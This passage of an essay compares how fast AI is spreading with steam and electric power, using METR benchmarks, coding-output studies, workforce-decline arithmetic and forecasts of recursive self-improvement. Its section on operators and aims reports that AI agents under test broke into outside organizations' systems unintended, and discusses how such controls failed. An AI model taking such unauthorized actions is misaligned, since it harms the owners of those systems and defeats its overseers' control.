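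The meaning of the task lengths is less clear. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR has since added longer tasks, but its new report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The original tasks also had answers that a computer could check. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they involved no other people or AI systems, and that mistakes rarely carried a penalty. Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard on work requiring judgement.

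The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's benchmark with records of AI use inside two companies. At Google, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR's headline figure uses a lower success rate, so Naam estimated what the benchmark trend implied at 80 per cent. It implied task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

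Part of this gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. The rest probably comes from the messiness of real work. Similarly, Watt's engine was excellent at pumping out mines but for decades was not worth buying for most other purposes.

### How many people use it

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, more than a tenth of the world's population a little over three years after launch. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. When the bureau then asked about use in any part of the business, about 18 per cent said yes at the end of 2025.

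Neither figure is comparable with horsepower. A firm counts as a user if one employee asks a chatbot to edit a letter, whereas a factory with one electric motor and fifty steam-driven machines adds very little to the electricity figures. The share of working hours in which people use AI is a closer match. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from surveys that it was nearly 6 per cent in the United States in August 2025.

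| | Start | Years to reach about 5% | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, share of power in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Earlier engines had already reached it | About 61 |
| Electric motors, share of power in US factories | First motors, 1883 | About 17 | About 36 |
| Generative AI, share of US working hours | ChatGPT, 2022 | Under 3 | Not reached |

By this measure, AI reached the first milestone about six times as fast as electric motors did. AI had an advantage because people could use it on computers and phones they already owned. The comparison also overstates AI's progress, because a motor did all the work of driving its machine, while a chatbot may save only a few minutes in an hour when someone uses it.

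### More code, but few more releases

Programming should show AI's effect on output earlier than most work, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The total gain was 140 per cent with assistants that write code on request and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

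AI coding tools have increased coding activity much more than software releases. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that the gain of up to 180 per cent in coding activity led to 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. For the newest tools alone, Quartz (2026) reports 741 per cent more lines of code and 20 per cent more releases. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

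Demirer and colleagues think that people have become the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. We can see what that implies with a standard formula, if we assume that coding and the human work around it matter equally:

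Y = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is finished software, C is coding, and H is the human work around coding. All three equal 1 before AI. The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

| Coding (C) | Human work around it (H) | Finished software (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

A 180 per cent increase in coding raises output by only 24 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that developers achieved. Unlimited coding would add almost nothing more. But if firms could also do twice as much reviewing and deciding, output would more than double. That would be the equivalent of taking out the shafts and belts. It might happen because firms reorganize or because AI learns to review and decide, so a small effect today is weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

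Other figures for software are harder to interpret. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that people are publishing software packages faster than before, and that GitHub now holds almost 2 million files of instructions for coding agents. It warns that these counts do not show how much usable software people have finished, or whether agents caused the increase.

### A trade that shrinks by 90 per cent

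The pace of change matters to workers because a trade can shrink without dismissing anyone only as fast as people leave it anyway. If careers last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread and nobody new joins, 2.5 per cent of the original workforce retires each year. At that rate, the trade takes 36 years to lose 90 per cent of its workers.

If the trade has to shrink by 90 per cent in 10 years, only 25 per cent of the original workers will have retired by then, so another 65 per cent will lose their jobs.

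| Time to shrink by 90% | Original workers who retire | Original workers who lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 36 years | 90% | 0% |
| 20 years | 50% | 40% |
| 10 years | 25% | 65% |
| 5 years | 12.5% | 77.5% |

If people left only by retiring, these would be the minimum losses, because they assume that firms never dismiss anyone who was going to retire within the period. But if a further 3 per cent of those remaining chose to move to other work each year, about 45 per cent of the workforce would lose their jobs over the decade instead of 65 per cent. People can move only if other occupations are hiring, which is less likely when AI is affecting many of them at once.

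Handloom weaving was in between. The number of weavers fell by 83 per cent between 1831 and 1850. On these assumptions, retirement would have accounted for about 48 percentage points of that fall, though real weavers had no pensions.

Even the painless decline has a drawback, because it works by shutting out young people for 36 years, though the harm may be small if they can train for other good jobs.

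### Whether faster is kinder

There is a reasonable case for spreading AI quickly. Britain's wage growth paused for about sixty years, so many people spent their whole working lives in the pause. If a pause with the same causes lasted six years, almost everyone would have time to share in the recovery.

Suppose a trade declines over 36 years and nobody has to leave, but everyone in it earns 20 per cent less than they could elsewhere. The average worker has 20 years left before retirement, so she loses the equivalent of four years' pay. In the ten-year decline, 65 per cent of workers lose their jobs. Those workers would each have to go without pay for about six years to make the average loss across the whole workforce as large. Most people find work sooner than that, so the fast decline could do less harm.

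The calculation depends on a worker's next job paying as well as the previous one and lasting. Workers who lose long-held jobs in mass layoffs often earn less for many years. If AI displaced them from their new occupation soon after the old one, they would have to change occupations again.

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse worry that institutions may not keep up with AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while people would make decisions about as slowly as before. At ten times the historical speed, the bombing of Hiroshima would have followed the discovery of nuclear fission by about eight months, and the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted thirty-one hours.

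The faster a technology develops, the more it can change before lawmakers respond. Parliament passed the first Factory Act with inspectors in 1833, thirty years after Horrocks patented his power loom. If technology had moved ten times as fast and Parliament had still taken thirty years, mills would have gone through three centuries' worth of change before the first inspector arrived. Lawmakers have started earlier with AI, but they are not obviously quicker. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they adopted it in 2024. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a thousandfold in three years, roughly the time the Act took to pass.

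Schooling is slower still. A child who starts school at 5 in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039. Nobody can say which skills employers will want then, and faster change makes them harder to predict. AI might help by tutoring children, or by drafting laws and checking their effects, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments should use it in such ways. But election campaigns, court hearings and growing up would still take time.

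In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the economy will change at anything like that speed. They expect new AI methods to arrive quickly, but think people and organizations limit how fast anyone can put them to use, especially where a mistake could kill someone. They therefore expect large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. The gap between code and releases is what they would predict.

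AI could still spread faster than electricity. David attributed electricity's delay to the cost of scrapping equipment that still worked. That cost is a much weaker reason for delay with AI, because firms can rent it by the hour and most of what has to change is habits and job descriptions. A new firm can also organize itself around AI from the start. But laws, liability and lack of trust could delay AI for just as long, and in hospitals that delay would be justified.

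The argument for faster change is strongest for AI research itself, where the people who develop the technology also use it and face few of these delays.

### Forecasts, 2023–2026

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth vary by more than a factor of twenty. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years, once businesses widely adopted it. That would be about four times what steam added at its peak. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5 per cent of tasks in that time. Both forecasts came before coding agents were in common use.

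Newer forecasts are mostly about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. METR studied this at Anthropic, which makes Claude, between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

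That result calls for caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version, saying it could help competitors. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If they were even partly right, very large gains on single tasks are producing a much smaller overall gain at Anthropic, as they did for the programmers on GitHub.

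The result still surprised some experts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

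Naam thinks such forecasts are far too fast. He notes that the original *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, had models completing tasks several months long by now, more than 100 times as long as the real tasks models complete, according to companies' own records. However, a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every 3.6 months, as it does for METR's tasks, the forecast would be about two years late but otherwise right.

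Naam's more important claim is about the rate of growth. He found that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, so the gap was widening. If that continues, AI will transform research much later than Todd expects. But Naam's evidence covers a few months at one company, and Todd is extending an equally short run of data from another.

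## Optimistic and pessimistic readings of the same history

Naam and Todd make different forecasts from a few months of AI data. Other writers draw on two centuries of history and disagree just as sharply about AI, although they accept most of the same facts.

*Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, a 2026 essay by an economic historian, treats the threshing machine as grounds for optimism. On American farms the machine took over exhausting work and let farmers cultivate more land, and the people it displaced found better-paid work on the railways. Threshing machines did much the same job in England, but the labourers who lost their winter earnings to them had no new land to plough in 1830 and almost no railways to build, and they rioted.

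Many optimists overlook such differences. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, draws the general lesson that technology makes lives better. Two other optimistic arguments are more specific.

### The case that workers got their share

ITIF published its argument in December 2025, in reply to a newspaper column by James Pethokoukis. He is usually an optimist about technology, but he worried that AI might bring another Engels' pause and that politicians would slow AI down instead of waiting for the pause to end. ITIF's reply comes to this:

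1. British workers received a roughly constant share of what the economy produced.
2. Their pay rose slowly at first because output per worker rose slowly, and because Britain had war debts and bad harvests.
3. Firms that bought machines had to cut their prices, because their competitors were buying the same machines.
4. Firms that use AI will face the same competition.
5. So workers will gain from AI about as fast as AI raises output, and slowing it down would only delay the gains.

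The claim about shares is fairly secure. ITIF cites a study covering 1820 to 1870, which starts too late to include much of Allen's pause, but Crafts's figures start in 1770 and are mostly consistent with the study. The claim about output also holds up. ITIF puts growth in output per worker below 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1830, and Crafts's estimate is similar.

Slow growth in British output largely clears the mill owners of having taken the workers' gains, although the workers still had to wait for those gains. It also leaves optimists with less evidence than they had before. If output grew that slowly, the British case cannot show who benefits when a technology raises output quickly, as enthusiasts expect AI to do.

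A steady labour share doesn't protect particular workers either. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed in a period when labour's share of income probably changed little.

The argument from mills to AI also depends on people continuing to earn wages. Competition between mill owners made cloth cheap, and workers could buy it because employers still paid them. If AI companies compete fiercely and the economy needs few workers, prices will fall, but many people will still have little money to spend.

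ITIF is also suspicious of the phrase "Engels' pause" because of what Engels's followers did. But Allen coined the name, and his evidence was wage and output data, so Engels's politics have no bearing on whether the pause happened.

### The normal-technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on wages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean minor. They consider AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea that it is something like a separate, superintelligent species.

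Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later restated the core of the argument, which we can put in four steps:

1. AI helps or harms people when someone puts it to use, not when someone develops it.
2. Products, habits, organizations and laws all have to change before a new ability affects society much, and they change slowly.
3. AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside it.
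4. So people will have time, probably decades, and many opportunities to steer its effects.

Their example of a slow organization is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day.

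Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI. In the slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares this shift to the industrial revolution, when work also changed almost completely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is mainly about speed. A Carnegie Endowment paper sorts people who debate AI and jobs into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. It puts them among the patient, who expect AI to displace some work and assist with other work over several decades. The excited expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. Slow change can still cause severe hardship, as it did for the weavers, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expect familiar harms such as inequality.

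*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rightly objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies, since something quite new could also start gradually. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are only recommending that we treat AI as we treat other powerful technologies, not classifying it. Their argument depends much more on whether the limits on AI come from outside the technology itself.

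The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks those limits will fail. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will do things Narayanan and Kapoor assume no AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better-designed model still faces the obstacles to building and using it. They concede that such self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, and that they would then probably be entirely wrong. METR's conclusion that progress at Anthropic has sped up is therefore awkward for them, although the speed-up is far short of a runaway loop.

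### The case that history is not reassuring

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a forum essay from 2026, accepts the comparison with earlier technologies and reaches a gloomy conclusion:

1. The best guides to AI are the largest technological changes of the past, above all farming and industry.
2. Both changes harmed the "vast majority" of the people they immediately affected, although later generations gained.
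3. So even if AI turns out well, people will probably live through a period when it does more harm than good.

According to the essay, farming brought more food but also some ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. The essay is less reliable on industry. It says that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which can't be right. A third of the population would have been most of the country's workers, and the main factory industries still employed only a small minority of workers in 1851. Its better evidence is the rise in deaths, especially of children, in the growing towns.

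Whether industry harmed most people also depends on the comparison used. Average real wages rose by 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820, but Crafts's calculation suggests that without the new industry, such fast population growth would have cut them by about a quarter. On that estimate, the average worker in 1820 earned about 50 per cent more than he would have without industry (1.12 / 0.75 ≈ 1.5). This may overstate the benefit, because industrial jobs probably caused some of the population growth by helping young couples to marry and have children. Neither comparison shows that most people lost pay, so if the essay is right that industry harmed the "vast majority", the harm must have been to their health or through longer working hours.

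The essay also uses examples from ChatGPT, which listed farming, writing, iron, fossil-fuelled industry, and electricity together with computing and telecommunications. Asked about their near-term impact, ChatGPT gave only benefits. Asked next whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people it first affected, it gave one for all five. The essay notes that this was a leading question, and such a case could be made against almost any technology.

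The essay also lists technologies that were good from the start, including vaccines, sanitation, refrigerators and bicycles. It suggests that technologies do harm at first when they change production or coordination, because those mostly help people who are already powerful. Electricity is a difficult case for this rule because it transformed production, yet American factory workers' pay rose quickly while motors were replacing steam. One reader objected that electrification had gone much more smoothly than the essay implied. The author agreed that this was arguable but said that electricity without information technology was a far smaller revolution.

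The essay gives 2:1 odds, a two-in-three chance, that people will widely agree that AI was clearly net negative for some period. The odds apply only if superintelligent AI exists in 2040 and transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, agree that the future has been at least moderately good. One terrible year followed by a century of plenty would count as such a period, so an optimist could accept these odds without believing that AI will harm most people.

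The essay also guesses that the bad period AI brings might last about a year, since farming's lasted about 10,000 years and industry's closer to 100. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and a short period could still include a nuclear war or an engineered plague, as the essay acknowledges.

### When to judge, and whose life to count

These writers disagree more about when to judge the industrial revolution, and by whose experience, than about what happened. The table uses figures from the earlier cases.

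| | Judged early | Judged later |
|---|---|---|
| British workers on average, from 1780 | 1840: pay buys 12% more | 1900: pay buys 2.5 times as much |
| Handloom weavers | In the boom: two or three times a labourer's wage | 1830: less than a third of their 1806 wage |
| US farm horses and mules, from 1840 | 1920: almost six times as many | 1959: a third fewer |

Optimists often advise patience. As machines spread, the average worker became better off over time, while weavers and horses became much worse off. Patience is therefore good advice only for people whose work will still be needed alongside machines.

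For the same reason, AI's benefits so far are weak evidence about its long-term effects. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* points out that the first effect of farming was more food, and that the first effects of industry were jobs and cheap goods. A handloom weaver in 1805 could have cited his own pay as proof that machines were good for weavers, but weavers' pay later collapsed.

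The forecast also depends on whether we add up everyone's welfare or average it. If a village of 100 people, each with a welfare of 10, becomes a town of 300 people with a welfare of 9 each, total welfare rises from 1,000 to 2,700 while the average falls. One reader used total welfare to defend farming, arguing that there were probably more well-off people in the year 1000 than there were people at all in 10,000 BC. The reply was that this is little comfort to people alive now who expect their own lives to get worse.

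Even without population growth, the people harmed by technological change may not be the ones who gain from it, because a pause in wage growth like Britain's can last longer than their careers.

*Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!* offers a different optimistic reading. It predicts that AI will make ordinary people more like factory owners, because free models are nearly as good as the best commercial ones and a laptop can now make digital products for a world market. This would spread ownership far more widely than the mills did. But cheap looms let newcomers crowd into handloom weaving, and cheap AI tools could let newcomers crowd into selling software from their laptops.

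### Operators and aims

Nineteenth-century machines needed people to run them. *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!* claims that AI still does, since it can write only the code that a person imagines. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar assumption when they expect people to work as controllers of AI. But an AI system that plans a project, carries it out and checks the result does much of the operator's job as well as the machine's. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks, much as DeLong did, what will be left for people once machines replace brain power as well as muscle.

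A reader of Transformer, an AI newsletter, similarly argues that a displaced textile worker could still be useful elsewhere in an industrial economy, whereas AI takes over the abilities people would bring to their next job. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) agrees that AI automates thinking instead of physical labour, but optimistically predicts that this will free people from routine mental work. Both could be right about the technology, because whether people benefit from being freed from work depends on whether they have another income.

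If AI needs no operators, the optimistic forecast that wages will catch up after a pause becomes much weaker, because British wages caught up while machines still needed people to run them. Some pessimistic forecasts weaken too. Mills harmed many people because they needed workers. They employed children, kept adults at work for as long as the engine ran, and drew families into towns without drains. AI doesn't need children to tend it or families to live near the data centre, so forecasters can't simply expect the illnesses and long hours of the early factory towns to return.

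Kishtainy thinks part of the outcome is still open. He reports that recent AI development has focused mostly on automation and that some economists want developers to build AI that creates work for people. Doing so could keep operators in demand for a while, if companies find it worthwhile.

The power loom also had no aims. Industrial machines did harm through accidents, side effects, or the choices of their owners and users. AI agents pursue goals and choose their own steps, including some that nobody asked for. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organizations' systems without anyone intending it.

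That fits badly with the claim that AI does harm only once people put it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor could count a test as a kind of use, but that would leave far fewer slow steps between a new ability and its effects. They also argue that people can control AI without solving alignment (giving it the aims we want), and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard. In the break-ins, two leading companies' controls failed, though better ones might have worked.

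If machines have their own aims, any forecast that assumes people will decide how to use them is less reliable, including the normal-technology argument. Part of the pessimistic essay is weaker too, because its rule that new technology first benefits the powerful assumes that owners control what they own. Its expectation that the bad period will be temporary may also be too hopeful, because people recovered from earlier revolutions by changing how they used machines that could not resist. The essay allows for this by raising the question of whether the arrival of a new, smarter species would be a better comparison than farming or industry.

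### One revolution, judged by survivors

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that technological revolutions turn out well nine times in ten or five times in ten. If she counts the industrial revolution as one that turned out well, that single case should raise her confidence in the higher rate only from 50 per cent to 64 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)).

The people who judge the industrial revolution are also mostly people who gained from it. The women who lost their spinning work are not alive to say whether the railways made up for it. Another reader of Transformer argues that we accept old technologies because we were born after them, not because humanity decided they were a good idea.

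Extinction causes a more serious problem. If a bad outcome means that nobody survives, then everyone who looks back will find that humanity came through, whether the odds were nine in ten or five in ten. On that reasoning the forecaster should stay at 50 per cent, and adding the farming revolution to her list wouldn't help. Some philosophers disagree, because she is more likely to exist at all if the odds of survival were good. She can probably learn more from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis than from survival itself.

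This problem affects the inference that because industrial civilization has not destroyed humanity so far, AI probably won't either. It does not affect the historical evidence on wages, lost trades, conquest or the world wars, because people lived to record them.
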